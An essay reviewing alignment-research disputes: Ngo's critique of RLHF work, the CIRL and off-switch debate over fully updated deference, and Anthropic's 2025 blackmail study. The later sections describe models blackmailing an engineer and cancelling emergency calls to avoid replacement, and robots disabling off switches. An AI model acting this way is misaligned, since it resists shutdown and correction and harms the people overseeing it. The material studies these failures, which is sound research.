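Many safety researchers had hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Ngo argues that the two kinds of research became almost impossible to tell apart at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. Researchers concerned about safety developed RLHF as a step toward supervising more capable systems, but it also made language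 models much more useful. Ngo cites OpenAI's report that its raters preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

OpenAI later launched ChatGPT, which drew on this work and on WebGPT, a web-browsing model. A senior researcher had justified WebGPT partly as an alignment project, on the theory that a model that could look things up would be more honest. The launch of ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into AI. Safety researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic also helped build large language models and then applied RLHF to them. In Ngo's view, each group could excuse its work on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway, when the others most likely to do it were safety researchers with the same excuse.

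Some researchers defended faster progress with the overhang argument, which holds that if developers hold back while computing power keeps growing, someone may later use all of it at once and make a sudden, dangerous leap. Ngo objected that people applied this argument to whatever they already wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other obstacle would slow progress later. A commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. According to the commenter, its defenders had always accepted that early work would bring powerful AI sooner, but claimed that progress would be slower once AI was close to dangerous, when each extra month of safety research would be worth the most.

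Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on supervising AI systems, replied at length. He agreed that his own choices resembled those Ngo criticized, and said he should change course if such work had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits of the work were close to zero. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they produce readable text that roughly describes their thinking. Marks thought safety work had improved things like these. He also argued that almost any progress on alignment will help sell AI products, because many of their most visible faults are alignment faults. If so, the commercial success of RLHF doesn't show that developing it was a mistake.

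Ngo answered that weighing the benefits would require comparisons with alternative histories that nobody can evaluate reliably. He cared more about how far people had been rationalizing what they wanted to do anyway. His answer moved the discussion from the effects of the research to the researchers' motives.

### Motives on both sides

Observers have similar trouble detecting rationalizing and grandstanding, though a person can rationalize without caring what anyone else thinks. Ngo made a mistake of this kind in the essay. He had praised researchers who kept dangerous ideas to themselves and contrasted them with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who he said had been unwilling to hold back even a paper on scaling laws. (Scaling laws describe how predictably language models improve with increases in size, training data and computing power.) Commenters told him that the paper had stayed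 unpublished for about six months, and one had heard from "a well-placed source" that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's unwillingness from his role as team leader and the paper's senior author. He withdrew the claim, though he suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei.

Ngo thinks many people in the field favor arguments for doing whatever feels important, partly because such work tends to bring money and prestige. The careers of the people he criticizes are hard to interpret as evidence for this. Paul Christiano, whose public writing did much to shape this style of alignment research, worked on RLHF at OpenAI. A commenter pointed out that Christiano left for a small organization doing theoretical research, which is surprising if prestige attracted him. Ngo replied that people gain less from each further year at an AI company, so his account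 also fits departures. If it fits both staying and leaving, neither is much evidence for it.

Readers could be just as suspicious of Ngo. He writes that alignment researchers as a community have forfeited "any moral right" to seek power in the name of altruism, and that he is "viscerally horrified" by his own past deference to OpenAI. A hostile reader could call the first remark ramping up and the second a display of emotion. One commenter told him that his contrarian opinions had earned him status, upvotes and probably more respect than he had at OpenAI. Ngo conceded that readers should be more skeptical of him because he recommends integrity after gaining money and prestige from working there.

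Yet everything Ngo wrote is also consistent with regretting something he took part in and wanting to stop others from repeating it. A public confession may be honest and harm the person making it, or it may be a way to look honest, and the words can be the same in both cases. To apply the disappointment test, readers would have to know how Ngo would have felt if nobody had admired him for the essay, and they can't learn that from the text. Critics who accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering have the same difficulty. Even an Anthropic researcher who was certain that Ngo was showing off would still need to answer his argument about RLHF.

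Asking the writer might not settle whether a comment is grandstanding, because even the writer might not know whether their wish for recognition was strong enough to make it so. One commenter had quit a job to help lead the German branch of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and had almost no money. The commenter couldn't imagine trading places with better-paid friends, but admitted to thinking about gaining status and money from the comment while writing it. The commenter posted it anyway, on the principle of aiming for truth and ignoring the consequences. This person seems unusually sincere, and by their own account also wanted recognition.

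It is also unclear which opinions earn moral credit in this field. In a comment on the essay, habryka wrote that among the people immediately around him, having worked at an AI company considerably damages a person's reputation, especially if the work was on capabilities. Someone from the same circle described deliberately keeping a social distance from company employees. Another commenter said that employees have high status in the wider professional community because they have money and are taken for experts. If Tosi and Warmke are right about incentives, defenders of AI companies would have reason to keep quiet in habryka's circle, as would critics in the wider community.

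The discussion under the essay went better than their theory might suggest. Ngo publicly withdrew the claim about Amodei. When a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a severe critic of AI companies, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF, Ngo said this moved him somewhat toward thinking the research had been "a reasonable bet at the time". Marks called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credited Ngo with showing why. These are small concessions in a single thread, and people who expected to be humiliated may have stayed away. Still, both men admitted to changing their minds, or doubting their own side, in front of readers who care a great deal about the subject.

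### The complaint of too little criticism

Ngo complains more broadly that safety researchers have criticized powerful people too little. He blames this on an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and a strong habit of charitable interpretation. Together, he says, they kept the community from openly recognizing who was deceiving themselves and who was lying.

Ngo's most convincing evidence comes from his own conduct. While writing the essay, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi related to the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. He also regrets believing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had defended rapid progress as a way to reduce the overhang of unused computing power. Ngo stopped believing him when he learned that Altman planned to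 raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power.

The rest of Ngo's evidence is mostly an absence of public criticism, which can have several causes. He found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there, and he notes that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier of AI development. But some people objected in private. One commenter remembered telling everyone involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was obviously poor. Company policy also kept people quiet, whether or not they feared reprisals. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal argument.

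Ngo calls it "pessimization" when people bring about the opposite of their stated goals. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects to his applying the idea to activist movements, arguing that ordinary failures explain most of these cases and that it is better to study those causes directly. RLHF could also be an ordinary failure, since its developers may have honestly misjudged how valuable it would be to their employers.

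Ngo proposes nearly the reverse of Flowerree and Satta's default rule. When people justify their work by appealing to alternative histories that are very hard to evaluate, he wants the community to assume they are rationalizing unless they have already shown a lot of integrity, for example by calling out a boss's harmful research plan. A commenter replied that rules this strict would require too much conformity and exclude too much work that might do good. Such rules would also punish honest people who have never had occasion to defy an employer.

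But Ngo has found a real weakness in the advice to answer the content of a criticism. Flowerree and Satta assume that people can judge one another's reasons on their merits. In this dispute, the reasons depend on what would have happened if some very capable researchers had stayed away from AI companies, which nobody can test. When people can't check an argument, they rely on how much they trust the person making it.

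Much of Ngo's case doesn't depend on motives. Readers can compare Altman's argument about computing power with his plans for chip factories without deciding whether he was lying. Ngo also proposes that people state publicly which beliefs their major decisions rest on, and say so when those beliefs turn out to be false. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention to keep Anthropic from advancing capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when the company began advancing them. They could have held him to his statement without guessing what he had wanted.

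## Demands for a complete solution and the dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Critics may reject a correct safety result, without questioning the researcher's motives, because it does not solve the alignment problem. This demand for a complete solution most affects partial results, which address one piece of the problem, and conditional results, which hold only under stated assumptions. It was central to the dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a 2016 mathematical model in which a robot helps a person whose goals it must infer. Nearly ten years later, one of the model's authors and one of the people who run LessWrong were still arguing about whether its critics had understood it.

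### The argument for the demand

Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for a demanding standard in *AGI Ruin*, which he posted on LessWrong in June 2022. He thinks a method for aligning a dangerously capable AI system must work the first time anyone relies on it, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. But he wrote that he would accept a system that carried out one decisive task for humanity with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He judged existing research to be nowhere near even this standard.

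The following month Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied a similar standard to other people's plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The hard part that most concerned him was what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new kinds of task but the good behavior its developers trained into it does not. Soares went through the plans of several named researchers and argued that most did not deal with this problem.

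If he is right, a plan that solves everything except the hard part may be worthless. It could even do harm by making a dangerous system look safe enough to build. Yudkowsky also thought such work draws effort away from the hard part. He said most people in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

Some researchers with similar views call an obstacle a "defeater" if anyone aligning a sufficiently powerful AI must eventually overcome it. They can accept that work which ignores defeaters is useful, perhaps because it prevents some smaller disaster, and still be alarmed that most of the field ignores them. A milder complaint is that mainstream safety work is valuable, but so many people already do it that one more researcher would help more by working on theory. Both complaints are about how the field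 divides its effort, and they don't show that a particular paper is bad, since a field could neglect its hardest problem even if every paper in it were excellent.

### The case for partial and conditional results

Christiano answered Yudkowsky in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted much of the list, including the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argued that researchers can still learn beforehand by watching weaker systems fail, trying remedies, and seeing which ones still work as the systems improve. He also expected AI to speed up alignment research before it could overpower people, so a method that works only on those earlier systems could help researchers find the next one.

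Much of this disagreement depends on how closely the weaker systems resemble the dangerous ones. If the change Soares describes is real and sudden, methods that passed every test before it may fail after it, and the tests will have made researchers overconfident. If abilities grow more gradually, most of what researchers learn from one system should apply to the next, and partial results will accumulate.

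Conditional results are also useful for developing theory. Suppose someone proves that a robot will accept correction if three assumptions hold. Showing that one of them is false limits where the theorem applies but doesn't disprove it, and engineers then know which condition they would have to meet. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author on the CIRL paper, considers it normal to develop theory using simplifying assumptions that are false. He also points out that CIRL is very hard to compute even with its simplifications.

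Critics often treat a claim that something would help as a claim that it would be enough. Andrew Critch, who went to work at Berkeley in 2017 partly because he kept encountering misreadings of CIRL, says this happens to him reliably on LessWrong. When he writes that something might improve the future with AI, or that a good future requires it, readers reply that it is not sufficient, and others rarely point out that he never said it was. He now begins by warning that his proposal will not save the world by itself, though he finds the readers' mistake forgivable given how much is at stake.

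A demand for completeness is also hard to act on when the critic doesn't explain it. A critic can write in a minute that a paper ignores the hard part, but convincing its author that this is the hard part may take weeks, because the two may disagree about what powerful AI will be like. Without that explanation, even a serious objection reads like a lazy comment. One complaint about Yudkowsky's sweeping judgments was that they did little to help authors fix the problems he saw and left newcomers thinking that nobody was doing valuable work. A company that is reluctant to publish a problem before it has a solution holds itself to much the same standard of completeness.

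### How CIRL works

CIRL is a response to the fact that people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a goal from a person's behavior so that nobody has to write it down. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors saw two flaws in using it for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning could learn to want coffee for itself instead of learning to bring it to the person. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of benefiting the person. Second, the technique assumes people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching,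 but quietly making a cup of coffee is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher explains the steps, shows where the spare coffee is, and lets the learner try.

A CIRL game therefore has two players, a human and a robot. θ (theta) stands for what the human wants, and only the human knows it. The game starts with a state of the world and a value of θ, drawn at random with probabilities that both players know. In each round, both players see the current state, choose an action, and see what the other did. The state s, the human's action a_H, and the robot's action a_R determine the probabilities of the next state and, together with θ, the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Both players receive the same reward, although the robot does not know θ and so cannot be sure how large the reward is. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning,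 and neither teaching nor learning has to be programmed as a separate goal.

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every value as equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot assumed that she was ignoring it, it could infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. But she could make one of each, worth 1. A robot that inferred from this that she values the two about equally would make 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.04 in the first round, she raises the total from 47.84 to 51.

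The best pair of strategies is hard to compute, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the problem reduces to one with a single decision maker who cannot see everything about the world, which is much easier than the general problem for two. They also showed that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its current beliefs about θ. They warned that finding the best pair was not the same as "solving" a CIRL game, because a real person and a real robot cannot coordinate perfectly in advance.

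*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presented CIRL as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", but it also derived an approximate algorithm, and later work made CIRL look more like something to run on a computer. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, found an exponentially faster way to compute the optimal solution. Their method also let them drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. A reader who met CIRL through this work could easily have taken it for a method of building aligned robots.

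### The off-switch result

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of model to study a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, without letting the person intervene. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to maximize the value to the person, but it is unsure what the action is worth to her.

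Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a person who knows the value, she will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than the next best choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this gain Δ (delta). For a person who always chooses correctly, and an action worth an unknown amount U, they prove that

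Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first quantity is the expected benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, here 6. The second is the expected harm it would do by acting at once, here 4. The gain is the smaller of the two, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

A robot that is certain of a +10 payoff gains nothing by deferring, because it gets 10 either way. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, deferring lowers its expected payoff. The last column below shows the results for a person who makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

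| Robot's belief and choice | Person never errs | Person errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent sure of +10, acts at once | 2 | 2 |
| 60 percent sure of +10, defers | 6 | 5 |
| Certain of +10, acts at once | 10 | 10 |
| Certain of +10, defers | 10 | 9 |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise notes that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. Sometimes it clearly shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They worked out the case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain is then

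Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring helps when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices follow her interests closely. It stops helping when the robot expects a large benefit or harm and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

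Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, a robot more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to defer but was less useful to the person, especially when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors concluded that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

### Fully updated deference

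The main objection to relying on this result is that the robot may not stay uncertain. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because it can learn about the person's goals from her decision. As it learns more, it has less left to learn from her decision, and once it has learned all it can, it no longer has this incentive to defer.

With the numbers above, let p be the robot's probability that the action is worth +10, and suppose the person errs one time in ten. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 1, so the robot does better by disabling the switch when p is above 0.9. At 95 percent, for example, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5. If the person never erred, deferring would never be worse than acting, but its advantage would still shrink to zero as p approached 1, and even a small loss from waiting could then make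 acting better.

This would prevent a mistake if the robot were right, but the robot may be confidently wrong. Suppose none of the goals its designers allowed it to consider accounts for a harmful side effect, so it is sure an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −10. The person sees the side effect and reaches for the switch. The robot has no way to represent her reason, so it treats her decision as one of her occasional errors. Ryan Carey's workshop paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* makes an argument of this kind, showing how errors in the robot's model of the reward can remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands.

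The original paper already contained part of the objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the incentive falling to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. They also acknowledged an "important limitation" of their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the example, a robot that could learn the true value this way would expect 6, compared with 5 from deferring to the person who errs. But the limitation took up only a sentence or two near the end of the paper, and neither it nor the plot appeared in the abstract.

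Hadfield-Menell says he understands the problem and has never thought that uncertainty about goals solves alignment. He concludes from CIRL that anyone who proposes a solution should be able to explain how the system will keep an appropriate amount of uncertainty. Fully updated deference is a good example of using CIRL this way, because the model lets researchers calculate when the incentive to defer fails.

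Hadfield-Menell and Yudkowsky may disagree less about the mathematics than about which assumptions to keep. Hadfield-Menell recalls telling Yudkowsky that alignment probably can't be solved under Yudkowsky's assumptions, and he cites *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021), which he coauthored, in support. In its model, a person cares about many features of the world and gives an AI a goal that mentions only some of them. The paper identifies the conditions under which pursuing any such goal without limit makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. Letting the person revise the goal over time can lead to better results. Hadfield-Menell thinks the next step is to question the assumption of a perfectly rational AI with full information about its goal, which he says LessWrong's school of alignment research treats as almost a religious conviction.

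### The exchange between Hadfield-Menell and Habryka

Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT, made these complaints on X over several days in about 2025. He wrote that LessWrong's alignment community seems "intentionally designed" to keep out people with other intellectual commitments. Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong moderator who posts there as habryka, disputed this at length. They were arguing about how the community had treated an idea for most of a decade, not about one particular review or post.

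Hadfield-Menell's main complaint was that critics attacked a claim the paper never made. He had meant CIRL as a language for describing a class of alignment problems precisely and comparing possible solutions. For ten years, he said, people from the community came to his lab or found him at conferences to persuade him that CIRL was not a solution, which he already believed. He would have welcomed the reply that uncertainty about goals matters but is not enough, if people had then studied how to preserve that uncertainty. Instead, he said, they used the framework to show that the work was a dead end.

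Habryka answered that LessWrong had engaged with CIRL more than with almost any other idea, counting over 100 posts and at least 500 comments. He had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject. He said that at least five people had worked on it full time for years, and that this was more than it deserved.

He also said that critics were responding to Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the paper and a much better-known researcher. By Habryka's account, Russell promoted CIRL as the new framework for developing AI and claimed that it solved large parts of alignment that it clearly doesn't solve. Habryka quoted Russell or his colleagues as saying that uncertainty about what people want is necessary and sufficient to give a machine a reason to let them turn it off. This is accurate for the simplest version of the off-switch game, but it leaves out the condition that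 the person chooses well and the possibility that the uncertainty may run out.

Habryka searched LessWrong and found no comment in which Hadfield-Menell had corrected the misunderstanding. Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there. He had explained himself many times in person, and he expected a hostile reception online. Habryka thought he would have received a detailed and fair hearing.

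The two sets of facts are compatible. A hundred posts could all discuss Russell's version of CIRL whether or not their writers had read the paper. Hadfield-Menell's silence on LessWrong explains why strangers kept misunderstanding him, but not why people who had just heard him explain his work kept arguing.

They also disagreed about whether critics should judge a paper on its own. Hadfield-Menell wanted readers to evaluate its claims and evidence. Habryka said he would use all the context he had, including what coauthors say elsewhere. He gave the example of a paper about nuclear deterrence whose more famous coauthor keeps telling everyone that the problem is solved and that the United States should adopt the plan immediately. The other author, he argued, could hardly be surprised when people ask whether the plan would work. Hadfield-Menell replied that critics should object to the public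 statement but not let it stop them from using the technical work.

Both points seem right. It is fair to criticize public statements, which can also help readers understand why a piece of mathematics matters. But a false statement by Russell would not make a theorem false, and a critic can ask the author what he meant when they are in the same room.

Hadfield-Menell's best documented example of misreading comes from Carey's paper. Carey wrote that he was relaxing an assumption to allow for errors in the robot's model. This gave the impression that Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others had not considered such errors in their 2017 paper, when they had analyzed how performance declines if the robot misunderstands what people care about. Carey was plainly responding to published papers and not to Russell's speeches, so Habryka's explanation doesn't apply to this mistake. The mistake doesn't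 refute Carey's argument that a robot with the wrong model may ignore a shutdown command.

The exchange became harsh. When a participant doubted that Russell's work did much to reduce the risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell asked for questions or critiques. The participant answered that CIRL was of limited use because companies don't train their leading models that way, and Hadfield-Menell replied that he didn't think the participant was a serious person. Habryka told Hadfield-Menell, "I am not here to make you feel welcome," which Hadfield-Menell took as an admission. Habryka later spent over an hour on a conciliatory summary. He wrote that a conversation with another researcher had helped him see something he had missed in the off-switch paper, and that it was sad that Hadfield-Menell's own view of CIRL had received so little attention. Hadfield-Menell refused to read the summary because it began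 by disputing what he had said about academic norms, and Habryka responded with an insult.

Hadfield-Menell said that such behavior drives away people with academic training. It seems to have kept him off LessWrong, but he continued to write about alignment for conferences. He said it also affects how often he cites LessWrong and whether he recommends it to his students. These losses to the forum, and perhaps to the students, are smaller than the loss of a researcher would be.

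### Chan's middle position

Lawrence Chan had been a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's center at Berkeley, and also knew LessWrong well. He agreed with Habryka that Russell had described CIRL differently in public and that Hadfield-Menell had not tried to explain himself on the site. He was less convinced that LessWrong had engaged with the idea well. He guessed that the median commenter had not read the paper, or had read it only after hearing a lot of criticism of it. He also thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deserved part of the blame for treating CIRL and the off-switch paper uncharitably.

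Hadfield-Menell had explained to Chan in about 2017 that CIRL was a framework, and Chan regretted never writing this up. Rohin Shah, another CHAI researcher, had however posted a similar explanation on LessWrong, writing that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint" for an aligned AI system and was supposed to bring conceptual clarity. Chan took Shah's need to say so as a sign that the misunderstanding was widespread.

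Chan also found the misunderstanding among academics, which weakens Hadfield-Menell's claim that his colleagues had no such trouble. Some papers from CHAI treated CIRL as an algorithm, and Chan placed the work by Malik and colleagues closer to that side, though he allowed that it might count as theory. The misunderstanding was worse among peer reviewers. He recalled that they had harshly criticized one paper because they mistook a framework for an algorithm, and had complained that another contained no new algorithm. The papers faced these demands for something they didn't offer even though the reviews were confidential.

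Chan reported an informal survey in which about two-thirds of the graduate students at CHAI, Russell's research center, sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell in a debate about CIRL-like systems. Chan added that Russell's actual beliefs are more nuanced than his public statements. An informal survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that the objection about fully updated deference persuaded people who knew the model well and had no reason to be hostile to it.

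Chan thought someone like himself could have improved the discussion considerably by spending about 25 hours using CIRL to analyze alignment proposals that LessWrong readers already cared about, so that they could see what the framework was for. This diagnosis is more practical than either man's, because repeating that CIRL is a framework doesn't help much if nobody shows how to use it.

### Other researchers' experiences

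Hadfield-Menell first told the story of an economist who published a paper on alignment while Hadfield-Menell was in graduate school, and then posted about it on LessWrong. The paper had the form "if x, then y", and readers kept telling the economist that x was false. He asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again.

If accurate, this is the clearest case in the dispute of a demand for completeness driving a researcher away from the field. But Hadfield-Menell would not identify the economist, so nobody else could read the comments and judge for themselves. Habryka guessed that the story was misleading, because in his experience aggrieved people rarely summarize both sides fairly. He also said LessWrong is unusually good at distinguishing "if x, then y" from "x and y". The story rests on Hadfield-Menell's memory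 of a conversation, and the economist may have had other reasons for leaving the subject.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong, gave a checkable example from one of his own posts, which started from the premise that alignment problems in different parts of society interact strongly. Yudkowsky replied in the name of "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise" and, in Kulveit's view, never considered what would follow if the premise were true. Habryka agreed that the tone was bad but thought Yudkowsky had made a relevant point within the post's own framework. Kulveit, who kept posting afterwards, noted that Yudkowsky's comment had a score of only 1 on the Alignment Forum before he linked to it, so some experienced users must have voted it down.

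Michael Cohen's complaint was milder, and he did not feel that anyone had treated him rudely. He had designed an agent and says there is a proof that it would consider human extinction maximally bad. Readers objected that nobody could run it in practice, that it depended on an unrealistic assumption, and that it would need too much data. Cohen didn't dispute these problems, but he was disappointed that hardly anyone wanted to know whether they could be overcome. He suspected that people were reluctant to accept a result that would make them less pessimistic.

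Habryka suggested a simpler explanation, that the paper is very dense and papers like it get little attention whatever they conclude. He offered to try to present it more accessibly. Cohen's case suggests that a demand for completeness can lead readers to dismiss a paper without criticizing it harshly. They notice one unrealistic assumption, decide that the result is not a solution, and move on.

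### When the demand is fair

Whether it is fair to demand a complete solution depends first on what the work claims. The CIRL paper offers a definition. A critic could fairly object that the definition omits something essential, such as changes in people's goals, since θ stays fixed throughout the game. The objection that the paper does not solve alignment is true, but it does not contradict any claim the paper makes.

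Hadfield-Menell said the off-switch paper's strongest claim was that an appropriate level of uncertainty "leads to safer designs". But he and his colleagues also wrote in it that a CIRL formulation "naturally leads to corrigible incentives", meaning incentives to let people correct the system or turn it off. Fully updated deference shows that these incentives can disappear, so critics who raised it were addressing a claim in the paper, even if those who told Hadfield-Menell that he had not solved alignment were not.

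Other people's claims about the work matter too. If Russell or anyone else recommends building powerful AI on this model, it is fair to demand completeness, because a missing part could then get people killed. The same applies when a company uses a partial result to argue that its product is safe. Critics should direct the demand at whoever makes the larger claim. They may reasonably ask a coauthor whether he agrees, but once he has said no, there is little point in continuing to refute him. Later papers can also enlarge a claim unintentionally. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists CIRL among "contemporary approaches" that use differences in information to improve alignment, and a reader could easily mistake an approach for a proposed solution.

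Habryka believes CIRL took up the time of a noticeable share of the field's best researchers, many of whom later thought they could have used it better. Someone who asks for years of other people's work should explain how it might lead to the hard part of the problem. But to show that the effort was wasted, a critic has to compare it with what those researchers would otherwise have done. CIRL's incompleteness doesn't settle this, because every alternative in 2016 was also incomplete.

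Authors can make the test easier to apply by stating the limits of their results where readers will see them. If the abstract of the off-switch paper had said that the robot's incentive to defer disappears as its uncertainty does, critics would have had less to explain to Hadfield-Menell, and anyone who still called the result a solution would have contradicted the abstract.

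## The dispute over Anthropic's blackmail study

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new AI model, Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. The company explained in the same passage that the setting was fictional and that its testers had left the model no other way to resist. Government researchers, bloggers and a presidential adviser still criticized the work over the next year, for different reasons.

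### The tests and their results

Anthropic published the first results in Claude Opus 4's system card, a report on testing released with the model. In the test, Anthropic told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

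Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. It did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values. Earlier models also attempted blackmail, but less often. The card added that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical means of saving itself, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers had designed a scenario that left it only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. Anthropic judged that the worrying behavior it found did not amount to a major new risk, partly because the model showed no consistent harmful goals.

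In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its main results and caveats in *Agentic Misalignment*. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as email instead of only answering questions. In the main scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and learned that an executive named Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In some versions the system prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests, which conflicted with the company's new plans.

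The researchers also tried a scenario they called highly unrealistic. Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. They left out any model that canceled more than 1 percent of calls in a control version, where it had no reason to let Kyle die.

| Model | Blackmail attempts per 100 runs | Emergency calls canceled per 100 runs |
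|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80 | 54 |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79 | 94 |

Not every model did so badly. GPT-4.5 canceled the call in 7 runs out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

A hundred runs are enough to measure a model's response to one scenario fairly well. Claude Opus 4's true blackmail rate in the study's exact scenario is probably between 90 and 98 percent. But the runs all repeat the same story, so they give almost no indication of how often the model would blackmail someone at a real company.

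The researchers said much of this themselves. They had deliberately closed off the ethical options, they knew of no real case of such behavior, and they thought their prompts might have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The phrase comes from Chekhov's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. A model that reads about an affair and an imminent shutdown in a handful of emails may turn to blackmail because that is the obvious way to continue the story.

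The researchers also asked Claude whether the scenario was real. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, reported that it attempted blackmail in 55 percent of the runs it judged real and 6.5 percent of those it judged a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thought this was a bad sign for future testing. It may be, but the model sorted the runs itself, so something else about a run could have affected both its judgment and its behavior. Both rates are also far below the 96 percent found without the question, perhaps because asking it made the model more cautious or because the versions differed in other ways.

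### Contrived scenarios and claims about intentions

The most detailed methodological criticism came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examined research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want an AI system to have. The blackmail study was one of its examples.

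They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to talk. When he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim begged repeatedly for an orange. Earlier researchers had recorded the most impressive signing they saw without calculating how much of it would occur by chance.

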